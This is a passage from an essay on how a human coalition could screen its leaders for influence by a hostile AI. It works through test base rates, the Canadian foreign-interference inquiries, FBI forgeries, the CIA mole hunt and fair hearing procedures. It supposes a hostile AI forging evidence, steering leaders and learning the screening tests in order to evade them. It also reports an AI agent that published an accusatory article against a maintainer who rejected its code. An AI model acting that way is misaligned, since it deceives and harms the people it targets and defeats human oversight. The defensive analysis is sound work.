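| Shares half of the first test's false alarms | 12.7 | 2.9 | 23% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 22.8 | 3.2 | 14% |

A background check and a financial check will share errors if both depend on company filings that the hostile AI has forged. The regional leader who honestly changed her mind about a settlement set off four warning signs for one innocent reason. By contrast, if an investigator visits an adviser's former workplace and a colleague runs swap tests on the leader's assistant, both are less likely to be wrong at once. But a hostile AI trying to ruin a particular leader could plant evidence for several tests, so even two very different checks aren't fully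 independent.

The National Research Council explains that any dependence between tests reduces what the second one adds. It also found no serious research on combining polygraphs with other screening methods, so a coalition couldn't look up how much its own tests overlap. The coalition can at least list the records and people each result relies on, so that the panel doesn't count the same source twice.

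### When half the group is influenced

If the hostile AI has influenced half of the 200 people, the same test flags 90, of whom 80 are influenced, so a flagged person is now very probably influenced. The test clears the other 110, but 20 of them are also influenced. The coalition can no longer trust a clean result, because nearly one in five of the people who pass is working, perhaps unknowingly, in the hostile AI's interests.

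The National Research Council makes the same comparison with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Of the 4,800 who fail its strict polygraph test, 4,000 are guilty, which looks far better than the result for government employees. But 1,000 of the 5,200 who pass are also guilty.

The table shows how the meaning of the coalition's test changes with the base rate.

| People influenced, out of 200 | People flagged | Chance that a flagged person is influenced | Chance that a cleared person is influenced |
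|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 23 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 34 | 47% | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 89% | 18% |

A coalition should therefore use a second test differently depending on how common it thinks influence is. If it believes few people are influenced, it should take a flag seriously only when someone fails both tests. If it fears many are, it should give everyone both tests and trust only those who pass both. In a group of 200 with 100 influenced people, two independent tests would leave 85 trusted people, of whom 4 would be influenced. The coalition would also distrust 19 honest people, which it might accept for a small negotiating team but not for its whole leadership.

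Even those figures are optimistic, because an AI that had reached half the leadership would probably have reached some of the investigators too, and could learn what the tests measure. If it used that knowledge to halve the detection rate to 40%, 150 people would pass and 60 of them would be influenced. A panel chosen at random from the 200 would have an even chance of an influenced majority.

### Why nobody can fill in the formula

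The 80%, the 10% and the four influenced people are invented. The National Research Council points out that nobody screening people ever knows the true base rate, though a rough guess is sometimes possible. It notes that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. A coalition has no known case to base a guess on. The panel should therefore read a result against several base rates, as in the table above. If its decision would be the same at 2% and at 50%, it doesn't need to know which is right.

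The detection rate is just as hard to measure. Auditors of AI models can practise on planted faults, but nobody has a group of leaders whom a hostile AI is known to have steered. Even ten confirmed cases would be far too few, because a test that caught eight of them could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. Medical studies of a test's accuracy typically use at least several hundred people with the condition and several hundred without.

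A coalition could run its own trial. Volunteers would agree that a colleague might use an AI to steer their views on a minor issue at some point in the next two months. Investigators who didn't know which volunteers the colleague had chosen would then try to identify them. It would be valuable to learn that they did no better than guessing, but a good score would mean less. The National Research Council based its accuracy estimates on 57 polygraph studies, most of which used mock crimes, and thought the estimates were almost certainly too high for real investigations. People in mock crimes have little to lose, and a colleague playing the hostile AI for two months would be a much weaker opponent than a real hostile AI.

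### Canada's "semi-witting or witting" parliamentarians

Without a measured test, a panel has to rely on its reading of the evidence. Canada had a bitter public argument about one such reading in 2024. The National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP, 2024), whose members come from both houses and have security clearances, reviewed foreign interference. It heard from the prime minister, three ministers and 34 officials, and went through more than 4,000 documents. In the public version of its report, released in June, the committee said it had seen troubling intelligence that some parliamentarians were "semi-witting or witting" participants in foreign states' efforts to interfere. A semi-witting person knows part of what is going on or avoids finding out.

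The committee gave five examples of such conduct:

- asking foreign missions to mobilise community groups or businesses quietly during a campaign
- accepting disguised money or benefits, knowingly or through wilful blindness
- telling diplomats about colleagues' work or opinions, knowing that the diplomats would use this to put pressure on them
- improperly influencing colleagues or parliamentary business at a foreign official's request
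- passing on information, learned in confidence from the government, to a known foreign intelligence officer

The committee's report named nobody, even in its classified version. Global News began its article by stating that an unknown number of federal politicians were "knowingly working with hostile countries". This left out "semi-witting" and presented intelligence as fact, though the article later quoted the committee's phrase. Protesters outside the House of Commons called members "traitors", and those they confronted included Jenny Kwan, an alleged victim of foreign interference. Two party leaders read the classified report that month. Elizabeth May said she was relieved, while Jagmeet Singh said he was more alarmed than before.

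The House of Commons asked Marie-Josée Hogue's public inquiry to investigate. Her staff obtained the raw intelligence behind the report, much of which the committee had never seen, and questioned intelligence officials in private. The Foreign Interference Commission's *The Government’s Capacity to Detect, Deter and Counter Foreign Interference* (2025) sets out what they found.

Some of the intelligence was wrong. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) told its minister that an elected official had given confidential information to Indian officials. The government had already made that information public, which CSIS could have discovered from open sources. The committee had no way of knowing this and repeated the claim. In an unrelated case, CSIS linked a member of Parliament to a threat, but realised it had the wrong person when the prime minister's staff asked it to check.

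The committee also made mistakes of its own. It attributed two incidents to one member when the intelligence reports were about two people. In another case it named the wrong foreign country, and it presented a third party's claim that a member was compromised as CSIS's own assessment. It also called a foreign official an "undeclared intelligence officer", although he had declared his role to the Canadian government and the parliamentarian probably knew about it.

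In one case the committee wrote of "a textbook example of foreign interference" involving a "witting politician". CSIS had used the first phrase but not the second. It believed that the politician had knowingly accepted a foreign state's help but might not have understood this as foreign interference. CSIS had usually not assessed what parliamentarians knew, so when the committee called someone witting, that was generally the committee's own conclusion.

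### How summaries lose detail

Hogue could trace claims from the first operational reports through intelligence reports and assessments to the committee's classified report and then the public one. Each step shortened the text, and qualifications tended to disappear. The last step was the worst, because officials removed anything that might harm national security. Bo Basler, who coordinates CSIS's work on foreign interference, says in the Foreign Interference Commission's *In Camera Examination Summary* that this review looks for possible harm and doesn't check accuracy.

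The agencies had a chance to correct the committee's facts before publication. But they avoid commenting on a review body's conclusions or wording, and because the committee had named nobody, CSIS had to use the footnotes to guess whom each allegation concerned. A coalition should let the investigator who gathered the evidence read the final summary, with the names included, and object in writing to any sentence that overstates the evidence.

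According to NSICOP, a Chinese network had some contact with at least 11 candidates and 13 campaign staff in the 2019 election, and some of them seemed to be knowingly working for China. The committee had to correct a media report that counted the 11 candidates as members of the network. A coalition's investigators could easily make the same mistake with a list of everyone who had exchanged messages with an invented consultant.

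### What an adversary hopes for

Hogue compares the intelligence on parliamentarians with a police investigation of a criminal gang. Wiretaps may show that the gang thinks a certain public official is open to bribery. The police have learned something about the gang's plans, but the official may be corrupt or entirely honest. The police know little about the official because they were investigating the gang. CSIS was in the same position, since it was watching foreign states and collected information about politicians only incidentally.

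In one of the Canadian cases, a person working for India believed that a member of Parliament who had received financial support had agreed to back the Indian government's positions. Vanessa Lloyd, then CSIS's interim director, said this showed the adversary's intent but not its effect on the member. People who recruit politicians also have reasons to exaggerate their success to whoever pays them.

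Suppose a coalition obtained a file in which the hostile AI rated one of the coalition's council members as "receptive". The file would be good evidence that the AI had taken an interest in her, but weak evidence that she had done anything for it, because the AI might have misread a polite reply. The file might also be a forgery. Investigators should use it to decide where to look, then examine her drafts, contacts and decisions.

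### Whether Hogue understated the problem

Hogue saw no evidence of "traitors" in Parliament and thought the problem was perhaps less widespread than the public debate suggested. Her own account of the intelligence supports a reasonable objection. If CSIS seldom investigated parliamentarians, it would have missed much of what a guilty one did, and her finding, like a pass on the lenient polygraph test, would hardly change the odds.

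Allegations could still be worrying after they were corrected. The information that one member passed to a foreign intelligence officer turned out to be unclassified, but CSIS's witnesses still called the conversation itself a red flag. Basler said that the member whom the committee had linked to the wrong country had concerning relationships with both countries. He believed another member had a heightened awareness of what foreign interference was, although CSIS no longer considered the threat a concern. NSICOP regarded all the conduct it described as deeply unethical, whether or not it was illegal.

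Hogue acknowledged that some elected officials may have gone beyond normal diplomacy, or knowingly accepted foreign support without clearly understanding what it was part of. David Vigneault, a former director of CSIS, testified that the agency had very rarely suspected a member of being a threat to national security, and Hogue saw no reason to disagree.

She was right about the individual errors, most of which CSIS conceded. Her reassurance about Parliament as a whole is less secure. It is also mainly about whether anyone knowingly betrayed the country. That matters less to a coalition than whether someone is steering its decisions, because a politician can do a foreign state's work for years without being a traitor.

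### How to report a result

Much of the Canadian argument arose because people used single words such as "witting" and "compromised" to make several claims at once. A coalition's investigators should answer three questions separately: whether the hostile AI could reach the leader through a channel and whether it did (exposure), whether that contact changed what the leader decided (influence), and whether the leader understood whom the contact served (knowledge).

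A report on the deputy chief of staff who takes advice from the retired engineer might look like this. The findings are invented.

| Question | Finding | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Probable | Two years of messages from a man whom nobody at his supposed power station remembers | Whether the hostile AI or someone else wrote them |
| Influence | Likely on energy policy | Four of the six recommendations in her memos appear first in his messages | Whether she would have reached them anyway |
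| Knowledge | No evidence that she knew | She listed him on her declaration before anyone asked about him | What she thought when he avoided meeting her |

The investigators shouldn't combine these findings into one score, because cases that need different responses could get the same score. If they rated her 8 out of 10 for exposure, 7 for influence and 0 for knowledge, her average would be 5. A driver who knowingly sold the leader's diary to the hostile AI, but had no effect on any decision, might get 8, 0 and 7, which also averages 5. The coalition needs to re-examine its energy policy in her case and its security in his.

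The form also needs a way to record that nobody has examined a question. CSIS had mostly not assessed what parliamentarians knew, and the committee filled the gap with its own judgement. If investigators never looked at a leader's earlier drafts, they should write "not examined" under "influence", because "no evidence" would suggest they had looked and found nothing.

Each claim should be recorded with the name of whoever made it, because a summary can turn "a former aide told us he was compromised" into "we concluded that he was compromised." The investigators should also spend an hour checking whether public information contradicts the claim, which would have caught the mistake about confidential information in Canada. The file should also include the leader's own explanation.

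Investigators should date every finding, since it may not hold for long. Cherie Henderson, a retired CSIS official, described assessing whether someone is compromised as a sliding scale, on which a person can look guilty one day and much less so the next. Investigators should therefore state what new evidence would change each finding. If they find nothing, they should write something like "these four checks found nothing by 3 March" and list the checks they didn't make. They should avoid the word "cleared", because the next person to summarise the report would probably repeat it without the date or the list.

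## Acting on a finding without splitting the coalition

Before acting on even a careful report about one of its leaders, a coalition should ask who would benefit if it acted. A hostile AI that fails to steer a leader could try to get the coalition to remove that leader instead. The FBI used false accusations to weaken political groups, and the CIA once did itself lasting damage by hunting for traitors.

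### William Albertson

By 1964 William Albertson had belonged to the US Communist Party for about 35 years and was one of its senior officials in New York. The FBI considered him unusually capable, so it set out to make the party distrust him. Its laboratory forged an informer's report in his handwriting, on the kind of paper he used. Early on 25 June, agents got into a car he had just ridden in and left the report on the front seat.

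Green (1984), himself a party leader, recalls in *Forgery by Typewriter* that the party showed the report to experts, who said the handwriting was Albertson's. Within two weeks of the forgery, the party had expelled Albertson and announced that it had "irrefutable evidence". Albertson said the FBI had framed him, but he never persuaded the party. He and his wife had to change jobs and move house, and he died in 1972. Three years later, the FBI accidentally revealed the forgery when it released papers about its campaign against the Ku Klux Klan. They included one about Albertson, and the FBI had forgotten to delete his name in one place. In 1989 the government paid his widow $170,000.

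The experts could say only that the handwriting looked like Albertson's, which it did because the FBI had imitated it. The party also needed to know who could have left the report in the car. Dickinson College's *Who was William Albertson?* quotes the historian David Garrow, who argues that widespread suspicion of informers made such accusations easy to believe. The suspicion was well founded, since trials of party leaders and related cases had exposed more than 100 real informers.

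The FBI falsely labelled people as informers in all five of its covert programmes against domestic political groups between 1956 and 1971. In San Diego, it had a real informer remark at a meeting that it was "strange" that federal agents had arrested two men soon after a certain volunteer learned where they were. The other activists then shunned the volunteer. FBI officials said they avoided the tactic when they knew a group was killing suspected informers, but admitted that the tactic always carried some risk.

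The FBI also had fourteen of its offices interview contacts of one radical group at the same time, to make them think informers had infiltrated it at a high level. A coalition's investigators could cause the same alarm by accident if they suddenly questioned a dozen people about one leader. Regular interviews with people chosen at random would make any single interview less alarming.

### James Angleton's search for a mole

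James Angleton, who ran counterintelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, believed that the Soviet KGB had spies high up in the agency. He had some reason to worry, because Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer he often met in Washington, was a Soviet spy. Philby resigned under suspicion in 1951, but the British investigated him so half-heartedly that they had not settled the case when he fled to Moscow in 1963.

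Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, told the CIA that a mole called "Sasha" had worked for the agency in Germany. He thought Sasha's surname began with K and ended in "ski". According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), a history published in the CIA's own journal, Golitsyn was shown a list of employees with Slavic names and picked Klibanski, the birth name of an officer called Peter Karlow. The FBI investigated Karlow and concluded in 1963 that he wasn't Sasha, but the CIA pressed him to resign anyway.

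In 1964 Golitsyn gave details that led investigators to Igor Orlov, who had already stopped working for the CIA. By then Golitsyn was claiming that there might be 30 moles. Angleton arranged for him to read personnel files, and he found new suspects by speculating about what he read. One of them was Richard Kovich, whose career stalled although the FBI found no basis for investigating him. The FBI also saw no reason to investigate David Murphy, the head of the CIA's Soviet division, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970, but Angleton continued to distrust him.

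Royden names Orlov as the only real mole among Golitsyn's suspects. According to Deseret News's summary of *Molehunt*, by the journalist David Wise, the FBI never proved that even Orlov was a spy. Wise says the search damaged or destroyed the careers of more than 120 people. Karlow eventually received close to $500,000. The CIA also became so suspicious of Soviet volunteers that it turned away Adolf Tolkachev three times. Tolkachev, a defence researcher, later became its most important Soviet spy of the 1980s.

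No evidence could count against Angleton's theory. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted Golitsyn, the CIA decided the KGB had sent him. The agency interrogated him in isolation for more than three years. Angleton and his allies reasoned that any Soviet source who vouched for Nosenko must be a fake too. A CIA officer, Leonard McCoy, wrote 31 pages in Nosenko's defence, and when his chief rejected his argument, he went directly to the CIA's director. A separate office then took over the case and concluded in 1968 that Nosenko was genuine.

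Royden concludes that no counterintelligence officer should have unchecked authority and no defector should see files that go beyond what he himself reported. A coalition could apply both rules to its investigators and informants. It should also check separately whether a lead is true and whether it fits the person accused. Crime Library describes another case from these years, in which Norway's embassy in Moscow did have a spy, Gunvor Haavik, but suspicion fell on Ingeborg Lygren, who had replaced her as the ambassador's secretary.

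### Cheaper forgeries

In 1960 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, estimated that forging two handwritten pages would take about 24 hours of continuous work. By contrast, The Star's *Election deepfakes now ‘dangerously accessible’, says cyber consumer group* (2026) reports a Malaysian group's warning that a smartphone and 15 seconds of audio are enough to make a convincing fake video of a candidate. Some fakes already make politicians look disloyal. The Quint's *AI Videos Spread Unchecked During State Elections, Defying Labelling Rules* (2026) mentions a video that falsely showed Shashi Tharoor, an Indian opposition politician, praising Pakistan.

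An organisation may act on a fake before anyone has checked it. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of a Maryland high school, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He said from the start that he believed it was fake, but the school district removed him from his post. Police later found that the recording had been made with AI. American School & University's *Baltimore County (Maryland) district sued over fabricated AI recording* (2025) reports that police accused the school's athletic director of framing Eiswert for looking into possible misuse of school funds. Newsday reports that police patrolled Eiswert's home because of threats.

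An AI system may also attack someone's reputation on its own initiative. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a software library, rejected an AI agent's code, and in February 2026 the agent published an article accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) judged that the agent was acting autonomously. According to the AI Incident Database, the person running it later came forward.

A hostile AI could send a coalition's investigators forged messages, call records and invoices that support one another. Screening makes this easier because the investigators have to take accusations seriously, and an AI that knew their tests could fake the signs they look for. It could also time the forgeries to affect a vote. If a council is split five to four, suspending one of the five the day before a vote leaves a tie. The coalition should therefore let the suspended leader's own faction appoint a substitute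 who can vote.

### A scale of responses

The safest responses are those that do little harm if the leader turns out to be innocent. Let *p* be the chance that the hostile AI has influenced the leader, *H* the harm a response would prevent if it has, and *C* the harm the response would do if it hasn't. The response is worthwhile when *p* is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose replacing an assistant would prevent 20 units of harm if the leader is influenced, and cause 1 unit either way. The coalition should do it if *p* is above about 5%. Suppose removing the leader would prevent 100 units if the leader is influenced but cause 300 if the leader is innocent, since the coalition would lose a capable person, anger a faction and show the AI that forgery works. The coalition should then remove the leader only if *p* is above 75%. In the coalition of 200 described earlier, one failed test implied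 a 14% chance of influence, which would justify replacing the assistant but not removing the leader.

| Response | Evidence that would justify it | Cost | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the assistant or source | A slant or contact that nobody can explain | A few days' disruption | Restore it if further checks find nothing |
| Add an independent human adviser | Contact with the hostile AI is probable | A salary and some loss of privacy | The appointment ends after six months |
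| Require a second signature | Influence on important decisions is possible | Delay, and a rival may obstruct | It lapses after three months unless the panel renews it |
| Recuse the leader from one subject | Influence on that subject is likely | The coalition loses the leader's knowledge | The leader returns, and the council can reopen votes held meanwhile |
| Suspend the leader | Strong evidence of witting help, or of influence on many subjects | Suspicion may outlast the suspension | Reinstate the leader and say so publicly |
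| Remove the leader | Witting help that the panel still finds proven after an appeal, or influence the leader can't or won't end | The leader's faction may quit | The leader may stand again, but the damage may be permanent |

An unwitting leader who gives up a suspect adviser can usually stay, and may be the coalition's best witness. One who can't decide without the tool or person steering them will still have to go, but the coalition should describe the reason as inability to do the job, not disloyalty.

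A leader who knowingly helped the hostile AI should normally lose the post even if no decision changed, since the coalition can no longer rely on anything the leader says. Because the penalty is heavy, the panel should require evidence the AI could not easily have forged, such as a cash delivery that two people saw.

Suspension often turns out to be permanent. After a year's paid suspension, the FBI reinstated Frederic Whitehurst, a chemist who had criticised its crime laboratory, but he then resigned. Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. to Pay Settlement to FBI Whistle-Blower Whitehurst* reports that the government paid him $300,000 over his claim that it had spread false information to discredit him. He also received annuities for which the FBI had agreed to pay $1.166 million. A coalition should avoid suspending anyone when keeping them out of one subject would be enough.

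### A fair procedure

The coalition should write its procedure before it has a suspect. The time limits below are suggestions that nobody has tested.

Investigators should give the leader written notice within a week of opening a case. They could wait up to two more weeks if the notice would let someone else destroy evidence. The notice should describe the leader's alleged conduct, and knowing a suspect isn't enough to count. Beatrice Braude, for example, was friends with Judith Coplon, a US Justice Department employee who spied for the Soviet Union. Braude was not a spy, and the Congressional Record (1998) describes their friendship as purely social.

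The leader should see the original evidence, learn how the investigators got it, and be able to have their own expert examine it. Accused people are well placed to spot forgeries because they know where they were and what they wrote.

The leader should appear before the panel in person, with a colleague or lawyer, and be able to question the investigators and call witnesses. The panel should treat an accusation from someone nobody has met as a reason to investigate, and never as evidence.

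The panel should decide within 30 days of the notice, with one 30-day extension if it gives written reasons. After that, the case closes and any temporary measures end, unless new evidence turns up. Without such a rule, suspicion can last for years, as it did in Murphy's case. Angleton's continued distrust led the CIA's director to order yet another review of Murphy's file, which also found nothing.

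New people should hear any appeal, because those who made the first decision have a reason to defend it. The coalition could draw a second panel by lot and give it three weeks to decide. A leader facing removal would remain suspended until it does.

The coalition should publish nothing before the appeal ends. If the story leaks, the coalition can confirm that a review is under way and that nobody has reached a conclusion. After the appeal, it should say what the panel found and, if the accusation was false, send the correction to everyone who received the accusation. Eiswert sued over the recording a year later, and Law & Crime's headline *'Refused to correct the record'* quotes one of his complaints.

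Strict rules will sometimes protect a guilty leader. An appeal court overturned Coplon's conviction on a technicality, although her guilt was not in doubt. A coalition has less to lose from such a mistake than a court does, because it can still require a second person to sign off on the decisions of a leader it failed to remove.

### Evidence the coalition can't show

Sometimes showing a leader the evidence would reveal a source inside the hostile AI's network or a way of reading its messages. US prosecutors faced the same kind of problem in January 1989, when they dropped the main charges against Oliver North, a former White House aide, because a trial threatened to expose US secrets, according to a Justice Department news summary held by the Reagan Library (1989).

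Investigators should first look for other evidence they can show. For example, if a secret source reports that a leader's speechwriter works for the AI, investigators can ask for the speechwriter's drafts in an ordinary random check. They should tell the panel what prompted the check, so that the panel doesn't count the tip twice.

If the coalition finds no other option, it could appoint a trusted outsider to examine the secret evidence and argue the leader's side. Britain and Canada use special advocates similarly in some national-security cases. Such an advocate usually can't discuss the secret material with the accused, who may be the only person able to explain it. The leader should therefore get at least a summary specific enough to answer, such as "you received advice on the port contract from this man in March".

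Evidence that the leader has not seen should never justify more than recusal from one subject. Under this rule, a leader who knowingly serves the AI could keep the post because the coalition won't expose its source. But secret sources can be false. In the Second World War, Britain caught almost every German agent in the country and used many of them to send false reports to Germany. A hostile AI could similarly let a coalition "discover" a channel and then use that channel to denounce honest leaders. The coalition would be reluctant to show those messages to the people who could disprove them.

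### One case from first flag to outcome

Suppose the council is split five to four against a settlement with the hostile AI, and the head of a transport union is one of the five. Nine days before the vote, the investigators receive an anonymous file of 40 messages in which she seems to offer to sell her vote to a consultant. They open a case and tell nobody else on the council.

Two days later they hand her the notice and printed copies of the messages. She says she wrote about a dozen of them, all on rail freight, and that the others are fake. Her declaration already lists the consultant as someone she has never met. The panel asks her to stop consulting him and to stay out of the settlement vote, but decides against suspending her because the only evidence of bribery came from an anonymous sender. Her union sends a substitute, who votes against the settlement, so the majority holds.

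In the second week, an investigator finds that one of the disputed messages was supposedly sent from her phone while she was chairing a meeting, with all the phones locked in a box outside. The signed minutes and six witnesses confirm this. But the consultant's office is a dry cleaner's, and nobody in the freight business has heard of him. The panel keeps the case open because the consultant may be a front for the AI, even if someone forged the bribery messages.

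At the hearing on day 20, she brings the notebook in which she drafted her last two papers on freight. One argument came from her members, but another came from the consultant, and she hadn't checked it. Four days later the panel finds that contact with the hostile AI is probable, that it influenced one paper, and that nothing suggests she knew. It rejects the bribery allegation and lets her return to settlement business immediately. She has to drop the consultant permanently, work with a human adviser on freight and get a second signature on freight papers for six months. Someone else will redo the influenced paper.

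She appeals against the second signature, and the new panel shortens it to three months because the finding rests on a single paper. By then a newspaper has heard about the bribery allegation, so the coalition publishes a short statement saying that at least one of the messages was forged, that the panel found no evidence of bribery and that she is still on the council. The coalition never learns who sent the file. The AI may have sacrificed the consultant to remove an opponent of the settlement, or a rival may have found the real messages and added to them.

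### Limiting what one leader can do

Even with good tests and fair hearings, a coalition will probably miss somebody. It can reduce the damage by letting no leader make an irreversible decision alone. Royden recounts how Poland's communist secret police took over a resistance organisation called WiN. Its two main leaders had worked for the police from the start, and the police directed everything it did while Britain and the United States supported it. In 1952 the authorities rounded up its key leaders. Limits on individual leaders might not have saved WiN, because both main leaders were agents, but they could help a coalition in which the AI has reached only one or two of the leaders.

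Suppose each leader has a one in ten chance of being under the AI's influence. If one leader can sign an agreement alone, the AI has a 10% chance of being able to push through a harmful one. If two have to sign, and the AI reaches them independently, the chance falls to 1%. But either could refuse to sign, so the chance that the AI can block a good agreement rises from 10% to 19%. The coalition can limit this by sending any refusal to the full council within three days. If the two leaders share an assistant or an adviser, requiring both signatures gives much less protection.

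The coalition could also bar anyone who negotiates with the hostile AI from choosing the experts who assess the deal. The investigators need limits too. Angleton's staff could read all the operational files of the CIA's Soviet division, but the division knew nothing of what his staff was doing, and he kept his post for 20 years.

Critics could reasonably object that such limits slow decisions and weaken leadership. A hostile AI can act within seconds, while a coalition that waits for signatures may miss an offer or fail to stop an attack. Other organisations may not want to negotiate with someone who can't commit to anything. Members often follow a person more readily than a committee. If several people share each decision, nobody may feel responsible for a bad one. Sharing power also gives the coalition more people to screen.

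The objection is strongest in emergencies. A leader could be allowed to act alone for 72 hours, but only in ways the council can undo, such as shutting down a computer system or postponing a meeting. The AI could create an emergency to trigger this power, so signing a settlement or expelling a member organisation should always need the council's approval. In negotiations, the limits may even help, because a negotiator who needs the council's approval can more credibly refuse a bad offer.

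The critics are mostly right about ordinary business, and a leader shouldn't need a second signature to hire a driver or answer a journalist. The limits make sense for the ten or so decisions a year that the council already reserves for people working without AI. If second signatures often take more than a day, the coalition should let more people give them before it considers dropping the requirement.
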